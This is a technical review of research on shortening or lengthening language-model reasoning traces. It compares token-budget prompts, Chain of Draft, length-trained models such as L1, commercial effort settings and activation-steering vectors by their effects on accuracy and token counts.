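Other prompts state a token limit. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a phrase such as "use less than 50 tokens" to the usual request to think step by step. On one word problem, OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o-mini wrote 258 tokens without a limit, 86 with a limit of 50, and 157 with a limit of 10. Han and colleagues found this rebound repeatedly and explain that the model stops following a limit it cannot meet. The best limit is therefore not the lowest one, and it differs between questions. They searched for it by halving the limit until the answer became wrong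 or stopped getting shorter. That search requires knowing the right answer, so in the practical version the model first estimates how many tokens the question needs, and the estimate is put in the prompt.

With estimated budgets, GPT-4o-mini's average output on six sets of mostly mathematical questions fell from 461 tokens to 149, and its accuracy from 83.8% to 81.0%. The budgets hurt accuracy more on harder questions, lowering it from 78% to 70% on college-level problems but raising it by three points on grade-school ones.

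Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, limit each step and leave the number of steps open. Their prompt asks for at most five words per step, so that a subtraction problem about lollipops shrinks to "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". Nothing enforces the five words. The prompt also contains a few worked examples in this style, and these turn out to matter a great deal. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, the results were:

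| Model | Worked examples | Full steps: accuracy (tokens) | Drafts: accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 95.4% (205) | 91.1% (44) |
| GPT-4o | No | 94.8% (278) | 84.4% (76) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 90.4% (249) | 65.5% (74) |

Without example drafts, Claude was only 3.6 points more accurate when it wrote drafts than when it wrote no reasoning. Xu and colleagues suspect that a model needs examples to reason this way because such text is rare in training data. Four small models, each with about three billion parameters or fewer, lost between 8 and 27 points when they wrote drafts instead of full steps. On easier tasks, drafts did not reduce accuracy. Both large models solved all 250 coin-flip puzzles with either method, and Claude used 86% fewer tokens with drafts.

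### Why a thinking block may stay long

The models in those tests, from GPT-4o down to the small ones, are ordinary chat models, whose reasoning is part of the visible answer. Wang and colleagues tried the Token-Budget prompt on QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, next to their own word ban:

| Benchmark | No intervention: accuracy (tokens) | Token-Budget prompt | Word ban |
|---|---|---|---|
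| AIME 2024 | 42.0% (8,979) | 46.7% (8,734) | 42.0% (5,764) |
| AMC 2023 | 82.5% (4,143) | 82.5% (3,636) | 86.0% (3,396) |

The kind of prompt that cut GPT-4o-mini's tokens by two thirds cut QwQ's by 3% on AIME and 12% on AMC. QwQ's AIME score rose by 1.4 questions out of 30, which may well be chance. The experiment probably understates what the prompt can do, because Wang and colleagues ran this model, too, without the chat template in which it had learned to follow instructions.

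Training probably explains the rest. Developers train chat models on whole answers, and following the user's instructions is part of a good answer. But they train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. A trace that ignores a length limit therefore gets the same reward as one that respects it, or more if the extra checking catches a mistake. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, suggest this cause for the failures they measured. One of their examples also shows how an instruction can lengthen a trace when the model discusses it. Asked to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 began by restating the request and exceeded the limit before it reached the sum. The request for short thinking that lengthened s1-32B's traces on AIME may have backfired in a similar way.

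The type of training may also matter. Zhu and Li cite studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning when told to skip straight to the answer, while distilled models consistently followed instructions to think concisely.

Estimated token budgets in the prompt seem to have reduced the total tokens used by OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, but they may not have shortened its hidden reasoning much. On the college-level questions in the experiment by Han and colleagues, the budgets reduced its token use from 1,164 to 678, and its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.7%. The prompt without a budget asked for step-by-step thinking, which would normally produce a worked solution in the visible answer in addition to the hidden reasoning. When the prompt asked for a direct answer instead, o3-mini used 602 tokens. GPT-4o used 5 for the same request, so nearly all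 of o3-mini's 602 were presumably hidden reasoning. With a budget, o3-mini used only 76 tokens more than that, so the budget may have removed most of the visible solution and left the reasoning about as long as before. The published totals don't separate hidden reasoning from the visible answer.

### Instructions about the trace and about the answer

Kwon and colleagues measured how often models follow instructions about their reasoning traces. They paired each of 300 questions, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME, with one of six instructions and gave them to six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. The instruction applied either to the reasoning trace or to reasoning that the model had to write out in its visible response. Each question had the same instruction in both conditions, so the comparison mainly tests whether models' compliance depends on where the reasoning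 appears.

On average, the models followed instructions in 57.3% of responses but only 15.6% of reasoning traces. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which had the highest compliance in responses, followed instructions in 78.7% of its responses and 25.0% of its traces. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model, also complied in no more than 25% of its traces.

No model ever followed the style instructions to reason in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format. Models appeared to follow instructions about language more often, with every model scoring above 27% and DeepSeek-R1 scoring 100%. However, the requested language was English in 27% of these questions, so a model that ignored the instruction and always reasoned in English would score almost as well as the weakest model.

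The length instruction set a maximum number of words, and its results are harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues chose limits that a fifth of traces would meet anyway, so a model that ignored the instruction would score about 20%. But they computed the limits from the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, usually the tersest of the six models. The other five needed deeper cuts to pass, which may partly explain any low scores. Scoring is also all or nothing, so a model that cuts its trace from 2,000 words to 200 fails if the limit is 80, even though its user saves 90% of the cost. Compliance rates are therefore a poorer measure of token savings than they seem.

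The models complied less on harder benchmarks. Across the five sources of questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.78, and it stayed positive after Kwon and colleagues controlled for trace length. Each model's correlation rests on only five points. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who wants to shorten reasoning, because the hardest questions produce the longest traces.

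Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by about 17 points on average. Compliance with the word limit rose the most, because on the second attempt the models often reasoned about the conversation so far and wrote less about the question.

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added instructions. The instructions applied to the whole response (such as "Answer with less than 500 words", no commas, or a set closing phrase), so the results show how well reasoning models follow instructions in general and are only indirect evidence about the length of the reasoning trace. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.7% of the problems.

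Within some families, larger models complied more often. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, full compliance rose from 17% at 1.5 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion. Size was a poor predictor across families. Qwen3-4B (44%) did slightly better than a distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters (41%). s1-32B scored 21%, about half as much as the distilled Qwen model of the same size, which may help explain its odd reactions to requests about length.

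Fu and colleagues also trained models to see how reasoning training affects compliance. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell from 16.0% to 7.9% after fine-tuning on QwQ-32B's traces, and to 10.5% after reinforcement learning for correct answers. Adding a small reward for using the thinking format to the reinforcement learning raised the 10.5% to 14.5%. Mathematics scores rose by 10 to 15 points after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for correct answers alone. Compliance mostly fell in the three other base models too, but never by more than 2.1 points, or nine problems out of 420.

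Fu and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower compliance in the three models they checked for this. Because hard problems could cause both, the researchers also lengthened the traces of a 1.5B distilled model by budget forcing. As the number of inserted "Wait"s rose from two to eight, the model followed fewer of the instructions on grade-school problems. They attribute this to the instruction ending up too far from the answer. Consistent with this, repeating the instruction at the end of the trace raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 44% to 59%, though its mathematics score dropped from 70% to 64%. Repeating a request for shorter reasoning at that point cannot help, because the model has already written the trace.

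### Training a model to keep to a stated length

If models ignore these instructions because their training never rewarded following them, more training should help. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on traces rewritten to obey the instructions. With 238 examples, compliance rose from 11% to 27% and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With 953 examples, compliance reached 44% overall and 38% on the word limit, but accuracy fell to 68%.

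Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, got much further on length alone by using reinforcement learning. They added the sentence "Think for N tokens" to each of 40,000 mathematics problems, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a 1.5B reasoning model with the reward

r = 1[answer correct] − α |N − n|

where n is the length of the output and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. A second version, L1-Max, treats N as an upper limit. Its reward is zero for any wrong answer, and for a correct one it rises as the output gets shorter.

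The average output on mathematics came within about 3% of the requested length. Individual traces were further off, because overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average. The root-mean-square error was 18%, and another 500 training steps reduced it to 10%. Control was weaker outside mathematics, with average errors of 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge, where the questions often didn't need reasoning of the requested length.

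At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than budget forcing applied to the model it started from, partly because L1 fits its solution to the limit, while forcing cuts off a long solution near its beginning. L1 had also been trained for 700 steps to produce short solutions, and the model under budget forcing had not. The comparison therefore shows the value of the training more than any weakness of token forcing. On average, L1-Max matched a version of the original model trained with the same 4,000-token limit, but on AIME 2025 it solved 21.5% of problems, compared with 27.3% for the original model when allowed much longer traces.

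The s1 group had also trained a model on stated token limits, but it ignored them. That model imitated traces labelled with a limit, whereas L1 lost reward each time it missed the target. L1 can hit a token target on mathematics but still fails most other instructions. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, both versions of L1 fully complied on 19.8% of problems, compared with 14.5% for the model they were trained from.

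Aggarwal and Welleck also found that terms for self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512. Asking for fewer tokens therefore reduced checking as a share of the output as well as in total, although the prompt never mentioned it.

### What effort settings do in current models

From the user's side, the effort setting of a commercial model looks much like L1's instruction. Several benchmark papers from 2026 ran the same model at different levels. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning with 200 questions that each ask for a sequence of six events, gives both tokens and accuracy for the first answer:

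| Model | Effort | Reasoning tokens | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 472 | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 1,218 | 67.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 3,287 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,786 | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 5,280 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 5,773 | 6.0% |

Lowering GPT-6.1 Sol's effort setting from high to medium reduced reasoning tokens by 63% and accuracy by six points. Lowering it from high to low reduced tokens by 86% and accuracy by 13.5 points. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, high effort used 9% more tokens than medium and got far fewer sequences right.

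The effort setting usually changes reasoning length in the intended direction. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), no model's average reasoning length fell when its effort level rose. But the levels correspond to different lengths in different models. At their maximum levels, Claude Opus 4.6 used 1,076 reasoning tokens per trial and GPT-5.2 used 7,611.

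How much the extra tokens help depends on the task. On the business data tasks of *Argo-Bench* (2026), the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, and the last increase, from high to extra-high, still added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which has agents organise scattered information, high effort made GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens with no clear change in score (−1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7). *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports small differences for GPT-5.2 between medium and extra-high effort: +1.5 points on a general knowledge test, +2.3 on AIME 2025 and −0.5 on a programming benchmark. In cases like those in the last two papers, a user can lower the effort with very little loss in score.

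Low effort occasionally gives better results than high effort. *CLASHarness* (2026) compared the two in ten models that operate a computer. Five did better at high effort, four showed no difference, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and reached the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed rounds.

### The cheap alternative that steering now has to beat

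Most steering experiments use QwQ or the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and compare the vector with a prompt that asks for concise reasoning. Unlike L1, these models weren't trained to follow length instructions, so the prompt is a weak baseline. A vector that beats it gives owners of such a model a useful control that the developers left out, but this is little evidence about whether steering would beat a control that the developers built in.

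If a model has trained effort levels, lowering the effort is a simpler alternative to steering. It needs no labelled passages or search over layers, and the developer has already done the training. To justify the extra work, a steering vector has to preserve more accuracy than a lower effort level does at the same number of tokens. Researchers could test this on an open-weight model with an effort setting by plotting accuracy against token count for several steering strengths and all the effort levels.

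Steering could still be better than effort settings in two ways. First, a steering strength can take any value, while effort settings offer only a few levels, some of which may be treated as the same. According to *Argo-Bench*, Kimi K3 treats medium as high, and GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high. Second, steering might reduce checking more selectively. If effort settings work as L1's instruction does, they change the length of the reasoning and the share of checking together, and the user cannot change one without the other. A vector built from reflection steps might remove redundant checks and leave the derivation intact. To show that, an experiment has to count reflection steps as well as tokens, and compare the steered traces with low-effort traces of the same length.

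## A thinking-speed vector against early cut-off and appended "Wait"

Like budget forcing, a steering vector can shorten or lengthen a reasoning trace. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one vector that does both and compared it with early cut-off and appending "Wait". Applying the vector with a positive strength makes the model reason more tersely, while a negative strength makes it reason at greater length, with more checks.

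### From paired traces to a direction

The vector comes from pairs of fast and slow responses to the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the dataset that MATH500 is also drawn from. The slow responses are the model's ordinary ones. The fast ones are forced to start with the word "To", which leads to short, textbook-style reasoning. Lin and colleagues discarded pairs in which either answer was wrong, which left about 6,000.

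They kept only the first two paragraphs of each fast trace, out of about seven on average, and cut the slow trace to a similar length. Whole traces would have included signs that the thinking was about to end, so a vector built from them might have made the model stop early instead of reasoning briefly. Matching the lengths kept differences in token position out of the vector. They then recorded the hidden state of the last token in both passages at each layer.

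For 4,000 pairs, they subtracted one hidden state from the other, taking fast minus slow in half of the pairs and slow minus fast in the rest. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Reversing half of the differences has a purpose. Suppose each fast-minus-slow difference is m + e, where m is the shift common to all pairs and e varies from pair to pair with mean zero. PCA subtracts the average before looking for variation, so without the reversal it would remove m. With it, the average is about zero and the covariance is

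m mᵀ + Σ

where Σ is the covariance of e. If m is large compared with the variation in e, the first principal component lies close to m, so the result should resemble an ordinary mean-difference vector. PCA leaves the sign open, and the experimenters set it so that v points from slow to fast.

On 2,000 other pairs, this direction separated fast from slow almost perfectly in the late layers, so Lin and colleagues steered only those layers (for example, layers 19 to 27 of 28 in the 7B model). They added a separate vector at each layer, multiplied by the steering strength α, for every token of the response, including the visible answer. The additions accumulate over 9 to 20 layers, depending on the model. Few layers remain to process them, so part of the effect may resemble a fixed logit bias.

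### What speeding up costs

The experiments covered four models and four benchmarks: AIME 2024, MATH500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each score averages eight responses per question, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives the change in accuracy in points, averaged over the benchmarks, with the change in mean token count in brackets.

| Model | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 12 | α = 16 |
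|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.1 (−15%) | −2.3 (−33%) | −6.9 (−46%) | −11.2 (−60%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −3.3 (−26%) | −6.7 (−47%) | −15.5 (−65%) | −24.9 (−82%) |
| QwQ-32B | −0.2 (−11%) | −1.3 (−16%) | −1.8 (−21%) | −3.4 (−24%) |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 (−6%) | −2.1 (−12%) | −2.4 (−16%) | −3.1 (−19%) |

The two distilled models respond far more strongly than the other two, possibly because hidden states differ in size between models, so the same α is a larger push in some than in others. Because of this uneven sensitivity, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation, each model needs its own calibration.

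The averages combine benchmarks with very different results. At α = 16, the distilled 32B model's AIME score fell from 69.2% to 21.7%. At α = 4, the 7B model used 19% fewer tokens on GPQA Diamond and scored 1.2 points higher. The experiments did not include a random vector of the same magnitude as a control. However, positive strengths shortened the responses of all four models and negative strengths lengthened them, which would be unlikely if the vector were merely disturbing the models.

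### Compressing every step or cutting the trace off

To compare the vector with early cut-off, the experimenters stopped the unmodified model at the average length of the steered responses to the same question, then appended "Final Answer" and an opening box for it to fill in. Hard questions therefore got higher limits than easy ones, which makes this a stronger baseline than one limit for the whole benchmark. The vector still scored an average of 11.4, 11.2, 10.7 and 8.2 points higher at α = 16, 12, 8 and 4.

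Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model normally uses 300 tokens on each. If the program stops it at 1,500 tokens, the model has completed five steps and must guess the rest. If the model uses 150 tokens per step, it completes all ten within the same limit. The published examples show this kind of compression. On an AIME problem about a woman's morning walk, the 7B model ordinarily stops to sort out minutes and hours, checks the result against the second scenario and then recaps the whole solution. At α = 8, it goes through much the same equations without the check or the recap and reaches the same correct answer.

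But truncation should do well when the model already has the answer and the rest of the trace only re-checks it. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the first step where the correct answer appeared. In the median trace, that step came 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

This makes the 8.2-point lead at α = 4 look too large. On the benchmarks other than LiveCodeBench, steering at that strength shortened responses by about 15% and lowered accuracy by about one point, so early cut-off must have lost about nine points from a similar reduction. Part of that loss may be a real weakness of truncation, because responses to the same question vary in length. A limit set at the average length of the steered responses removes much of the longest ones, where the model may not have found the answer yet.

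The ten-token limit on the early cut-off baseline's answers probably explains another part of the gap. Ten tokens are enough for an AIME integer or a GPQA letter, but some MATH500 answers are longer, such as a pair of coordinates containing a fraction. The limit also prevented the model from finishing a calculation after the cut, while the steered model could write out a full solution after its thinking. A fairer baseline would end the thinking a few hundred tokens earlier and use those tokens for a worked answer.

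Lin and colleagues left LiveCodeBench out of this comparison because a program does not fit into ten tokens. For Qwen3-8B, this removed the benchmark where steering did worst. At α = 16, the model lost 9 points on LiveCodeBench and an average of about 1 point on the other three. The experiment therefore supports compressing reasoning over cutting it off abruptly on short-answer questions, but steering's lead is probably inflated.

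### Slowing down against appended "Wait"

Negative strengths raised accuracy by an average of 0.51 points at α = −2, 1.46 at −4 and 1.17 at −6. For comparison, the experimenters appended "Wait" to the model's response one to three times and collected a new answer each time. They describe adding the word after a finished response, as in Guojun Wu's test of hosted models, whereas s1 blocked the end-of-thinking token.

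| Model | α = −4 | One "Wait" | Three "Wait"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.7 (+21%) | −0.3 (+13%) | −1.2 (+69%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +2.0 (+32%) | 0.0 (+10%) | −0.7 (+124%) |
| QwQ-32B | +1.0 (+10%) | +0.1 (+4%) | −0.3 (+26%) |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.2 (+8%) | −1.9 (+2%) | −2.3 (+12%) |

With the 7B model, one appended "Wait" and steering at α = −2 each increased token count by about 13%, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points with "Wait" and rose by 0.9 points with steering. On GPQA Diamond, appending "Wait" three times tripled the same model's output to about 18,300 tokens, while its score fell from 46.6% to 43.9%.

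Most of Qwen3-8B's loss after one "Wait" came from LiveCodeBench, where its score dropped from 66.5% to 60.2%. Without that benchmark, one "Wait" lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points across the four models, so it was closer to useless than harmful on short-answer questions.

The gains from slowing down are small, and some could be due to chance. Tu and colleagues ran the distilled 7B model 30 times on AIME 2024 and found a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so an average of eight runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points. That model's 2.9-point gain on AIME at α = −4 could easily be luck. The results across the whole experiment are harder to attribute to chance, because all 16 combinations of model and benchmark scored above the unmodified model at α = −6, and at α = −4, 15 did and one tied.

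Stronger slowing added tokens without improving accuracy, as the averages for −4 and −6 show. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different vector, which moves hidden states towards or away from the end of the reasoning. At moderate strengths, this vector changed the reasoning's length smoothly with little effect on accuracy. Beyond a certain strength, the extra length came from repetitive loops instead of useful reasoning.

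### The vector beside the word "To"

Since forcing "To" produces the fast responses, the obvious alternative to the vector is to force "To" alone. Lin and colleagues tested this on the two distilled models with the same four benchmarks and sampling settings, but did not compare the results with those of the vector.

| Model | Method | Reduction in tokens | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
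| 7B | "To" | 5.4-fold | 60% |
| 7B | α = 16 | 2.5-fold | 81% |
| 32B | "To" | 3.3-fold | 68% |
| 32B | α = 12 | 2.9-fold | 79% |
| 32B | α = 16 | 5.5-fold | 66% |

The steering rows use mean token counts over the four benchmarks. Averaging the reductions on each benchmark instead gives 2.9, 3.1 and 5.5. For the 32B model, the vector is clearly better. At α = 12, it kept 11 percentage points more of the original accuracy than "To" did, at a fairly similar length. For the 7B model, the settings don't overlap, so telling which is better would require testing a stronger vector or a milder form of "To".

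Few users would want either method at these extremes. At α = 12, the 32B model averaged 58.7% accuracy with about 2,250 tokens, while the unmodified 7B model averaged 60.0% with about 7,600. Each token from the 32B model takes more than four times as much computation, so the 7B model uses less computation in total and is slightly more accurate.

The vector affects more than the opening word. At α = 8 and α = 16, the published traces still open with "Okay, so I", like ordinary slow ones, but the reasoning that follows is terse. Still, the opening word accounts for part of the direction. Lin and colleagues also built a vector from the first token of each trace, so that it mainly contrasted words such as "To" and "Alright". At α = 8, this vector cut the 7B model's tokens on GPQA Diamond by 21%, compared with 40% for the standard vector. It also kept more accuracy (47.2%, compared with 44.8%),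 as one would expect from a weaker intervention.

The thinking-speed vector may also work partly by changing how often the model produces the words that a ban would target. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) used a different vector to steer models between quick and deep thinking, and found that steering towards quick thinking made reflection tokens less likely. Lin and colleagues did not compare their vector with a logit penalty on those tokens or with a concision prompt, though both would have been useful comparisons.

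### Changing speed in the middle of a trace

A constant strength speeds up difficult passages as much as routine algebra. The adaptive version speeds up by default and slows down when the next token seems difficult. To estimate difficulty, the program multiplies the hidden states of earlier layers by the output matrix, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. It then measures how far these early predictions p(ℓ) are from the final prediction p(N):

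d = average over early layers ℓ of JSD(p(N), p(ℓ))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ. In mathematics traces, the tokens with the highest JSD included "Wait", "Alternatively", "equals" and "multiply".

The program compares d with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the last eight tokens. If d exceeds μ + λσ, the program sets α to −4. Otherwise, it raises α by 2 per token until α reaches 4. The model therefore slows down abruptly and returns to full speed four tokens later, unless it encounters another difficult token.

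Across the same four models on MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 points and token use fell by 8.6%. No score fell below the unmodified model's. The adaptive version was also more accurate than constant steering at similar response lengths. On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored 53.8% with 10,851 tokens, compared with 50.4% and 10,943 tokens at a constant α = 4.

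In one published example, the 7B model miscounts the sets whose largest element is a given number because it leaves out the set containing only that number. When the program slows the model down at the next "Wait", the model finds the mistake. When the program keeps α at 4, the model also writes "Wait" but repeats the error. The experimenters chose this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often slowing down corrects an answer.

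To test the difficulty estimate, Lin and colleagues replaced it with a coin flip between α = −4 and α = 4 at each token. On the 7B model, the adaptive version was 0.3 to 1.3 points more accurate and used 19–25% fewer tokens. But the token gap is weak evidence about the estimate, because the coin flip has an average strength of zero while the adaptive version spends much of its time speeding up. A better control would slow down at random places, as often as the adaptive version does.

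Other ablations show that improving both accuracy and length depends on mild settings. When the maximum strength rose from 4 to 8, the 7B model's AIME 2024 score fell from 53.8% to 48.3%, and the distilled 32B model's fell from 70.7% to 65.8%. The 32B model also scored only 64.4% with λ = 2.0, compared with 70.7% at the main experiment's 1.5. These tests used MATH500 and AIME 2024, two of the benchmarks in the headline result. If the tests guided the choice of settings, the scores on those two benchmarks could be inflated. But the average gain on the other two benchmarks was about 1.5 points, so tuning cannot explain all of the improvement.

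The paper describes the method as adding no overhead, but estimating difficulty takes computation. In the 7B model, the program reads seven early layers at every token, and each reading requires another multiplication by the output matrix. By a rough count, this adds about half the arithmetic the model normally does per token. The effect on waiting time may be much smaller, since memory speed often limits generation. Even so, generating 8.6% fewer tokens may not reduce computation or running time by the same percentage.

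### A later test beside other methods

Tu and colleagues later compared the thinking-speed method with several others on the distilled 7B model. One of these, early exit, stops the thinking once the model seems certain of its answer. Each entry gives accuracy, with the token count in brackets.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.0% (3,955) | 90.6% (1,214) | 50.0% (13,008) | 36.7% (15,245) |
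| Thinking-speed vector | 90.0% (2,818) | 86.4% (478) | 50.0% (12,588) | 40.0% (10,997) |
| Confidence-based early exit | 89.8% (2,143) | 90.6% (917) | 49.2% (9,839) | 36.7% (7,257) |
| Word ban | 89.6% (2,702) | 89.1% (794) | 40.0% (7,281) | 26.7% (9,302) |
| Chain of Draft prompt | 81.8% (1,976) | 85.4% (301) | 53.3% (11,419) | 33.3% (14,333) |

The vector's large lead over early cut-off disappears on MATH500 when the program chooses the stopping point by confidence. This confidence-based cut-off was as accurate as the vector and used 24% fewer tokens. On a set of algebra questions from MMLU, however, it scored 79% and the vector 90%. Compared with the word ban, the vector did best on AIME, but most of these scores seem to come from single runs, and a gap of ten points is only three questions. On GSM8K, the vector shortened responses much more than the ban did but lost more accuracy.

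Tu and colleagues' own method also responds to difficulty, but it reads the hidden states without changing them. At each paragraph break, it uses a linear formula to estimate from the hidden state how much reasoning remains, and it penalises reflection words more heavily when little remains. Over 30 runs on AIME 2024, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 54.7%, and its token use fell by 24%. With a constant penalty instead, accuracy dropped to 33.3%. For the same model and benchmark, Lin and colleagues' adaptive steering raised accuracy by 1.3 points and cut token use by 13%. A well-timed logit penalty can therefore do about as well as this kind of steering, although the timing still requires access to the hidden states.

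## Reflection vectors against word bans and prompts

The thinking-speed vector makes a model terser in every kind of step, including both new derivations and checks of earlier results. Reflection vectors are meant to remove the checks and leave the derivation alone. Researchers build them by contrasting reflection steps with ordinary steps in the model's own traces. A word ban is the natural comparison because it targets the same reflection steps by blocking the words that open them.

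### How ReflCtrl builds and applies its vector

Yan, Sun and Weng (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, split each trace at its blank lines and treated every block of text in between as one step. A step counted as reflection if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". At the first token of each step, they recorded what the attention part and the MLP of every layer added to the hidden state. The vector for each part is a difference of averages:

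d(ℓ) = mean of z(ℓ) over reflection steps − mean of z(ℓ) over other steps

Here z(ℓ) is the output of either attention or the MLP in layer ℓ, so each layer has two vectors. All the vectors come from traces on GSM8K. During generation, the program adds αd(ℓ) in every layer except the first six and the last six, and a negative α reduces reflection.

These vectors are not rescaled, so an edit with α = −1 would roughly move the average reflection step onto the average ordinary step. The strongest setting in the main experiments, α = −0.96, comes close to that, but the combined shift may be larger because edits in early layers also change what later layers produce.

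The program adds the vectors only at the start of a new step, just after the model has written a blank line. Steps average about 40 tokens in the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so this edits roughly one token in 40. When Yan and colleagues steered the same model at every token, its GSM8K accuracy dropped sharply at strengths below −0.2 or above 0.3. Steering only at step starts kept accuracy close to the unmodified level over the whole range of strengths.

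That contrast alone is weak evidence, because steering at every token applies about 40 times as many edits at the same α. Steering at step starts was also more accurate at equal trace lengths, which is stronger evidence. A likely reason is that the model either begins another check or continues the derivation at the start of a step, so the vector can influence which it does. In the middle of a calculation, the vector mostly disturbs the arithmetic and the attention cache because there is no such choice to influence.

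### How much accuracy the savings cost

Each entry below averages ten runs and gives accuracy, with the token count in brackets.

| Model | Benchmark | No intervention | α = −0.48 | α = −0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.50% (1,489) | 96.50% (1,163) | 96.36% (1,007) |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.06% (3,786) | 92.58% (3,253) | 92.72% (2,993) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 95.15% (1,316) | 95.15% (880) | 95.07% (748) |
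| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH500 | 91.44% (3,315) | 90.18% (2,535) | 89.22% (2,247) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 90.09% (1,596) | 89.46% (1,033) | 88.34% (821) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 85.98% (4,001) | 84.46% (3,124) | 82.14% (2,738) |

At the stronger setting, QwQ-32B used 32.4% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost 0.14 points. The Llama model used 31.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 but lost 3.84 points. Half that strength gave most of the token reduction in every row.

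Yan and colleagues conclude that stronger models have more redundant reflection. Results on GSM8K from three Qwen models distilled in the same way support this. At α = −0.96, the loss shrank from 1.57 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.89 at 7 billion and 0.08 at 14 billion. But the 14B model lost 2.2 points on MATH500, so how hard the questions are for a given model seems to matter at least as much as its size. QwQ-32B held up on both benchmarks. It is the largest of these models and the only one that is not distilled, so either difference could explain this.

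Vectors built from grade-school arithmetic also worked in other subjects. On three parts of MMLU (accounting, computer science and formal logic), the 14B model and QwQ-32B used 11–34% fewer tokens at α = −0.96, and their accuracy changed by less than a point. The Llama model lost 1.6 to 7.7 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, none of the three models lost accuracy, and they used 20–24% fewer tokens.

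The Llama model's losses on MATH500 fell in an unexpected place. Yan and colleagues grouped the questions by how often the unmodified model solved them in ten attempts:

| Solved without steering | Questions | Accuracy before and after | Token saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of attempts | 399 | 98.0% → 94.8% | 33% |
| 50–80% | 41 | 60.0% → 53.2% | 26% |
| Less than 50% | 60 | 12.5% → 12.3% | 20% |

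About four fifths of the lost answers were on questions that the model normally gets right, where the checks might have seemed unnecessary. Some of this concentration may be a statistical artefact. If the ten attempts used to group the questions also supplied the "before" scores, questions that the model did well on by luck ended up in the top group, and it would have done somewhat worse on them in any new run. The same effect would hide a loss in the bottom group, where the model had few correct answers to lose anyway.

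### What disappears from the trace

On GSM8K, steering the 7B Qwen model at α = −0.96 cut reflection steps from 492 tokens to 120 and all other steps from 997 to 660. Across the 1.5B and 7B models and both strengths, the percentage drop in reflection tokens was two to three times the drop in other tokens, which is reasonable evidence that the vector is selective. But nearly half of the tokens removed from the 7B model's traces (337 of 709) came from steps not classified as reflection.

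Some of those steps were probably checks as well. A check often runs over several paragraphs, only one of which contains a keyword such as "Wait". To test the keyword labels, Yan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge 28,413 steps. The keywords matched 59% of the places where Qwen3-32B marked the start of a reflection, and 65% of the steps they flagged were labeled correctly.

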